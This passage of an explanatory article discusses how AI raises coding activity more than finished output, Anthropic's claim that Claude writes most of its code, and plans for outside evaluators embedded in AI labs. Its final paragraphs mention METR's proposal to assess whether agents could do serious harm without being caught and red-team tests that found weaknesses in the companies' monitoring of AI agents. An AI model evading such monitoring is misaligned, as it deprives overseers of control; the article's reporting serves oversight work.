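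Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors may have preferred their own approach to the problem. The result also doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, because OpenAI described an assistant for well-defined tasks, while Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open questions and let them choose the experiments. But the result is a reason not to treat the "intern" as a researcher who needs only a little more experience.

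### From more code to finished products

When AI greatly increases the amount of work done, the final output may grow much less. In results MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives one possible explanation. If AI makes a share f of a process s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

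overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

A 180% increase brings coding to 2.8 times its original level. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast, but writing code originally took only 36% of the time needed to produce a release, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.64 + 0.36/2.8), or about 1.3. That would account for the 30% increase. The 36% share is only an illustration, and other causes are possible, such as programmers making more small changes or starting more projects that they never finish.

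The remaining time goes to tasks such as deciding what to build and checking the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. The 80% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much faster the company produces new models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so it uses the company's internal evidence.

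The lack of extra downloads may mean that the additional software is of little use, but people also have limited time to try new programs, so downloads could stay flat even if the software were good. For a laboratory, a better measure of final output might be how much computing it needs to train a model of a given ability, since better research should reduce this.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

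Embedded evaluators could check much of what outsiders now have to take on trust. They could search training data for benchmark solutions, find out how many runs a laboratory made before publishing a score, and test models without the classifiers that interfered with evaluations of Fable 5. They could also check Anthropic's figure of 26% for the share of research work led by Claude. For example, they could pick 200 pieces of work at random and have people judge which ones Claude had led, without seeing Claude's own ratings. If the judges also arrived at 26%, the margin of error would be about plus or minus six percentage points.

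METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers let outsiders analyse how much automation is speeding up their progress, study internal incidents, and assess whether a company's agents could do serious harm without being caught. This would give everyone better evidence for judging whether a model meets their definition of AGI, though it would not settle the question.

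The evaluators' independence would matter as much as their access. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that they were checking for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR had more editorial independence in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it private information. METR takes no payment for such work, though some companies let it use their models for free.

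Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the company's August risk report but had not done so when Zvi Mowshowitz examined the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR did publish reviews of two of the report's sections, on 20 October and 5 November.

Outside researchers have done some testing inside the companies' systems. A METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents and published the results in March, well before Amodei's promise. In October, METR reported a similar three-week test at OpenAI by one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both tests found new vulnerabilities, but they were temporary and covered security, not benchmark scores or claims about automated research. METR's list of its work up to 5 November includes no permanent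 team at either company, and neither company seems to have announced one.
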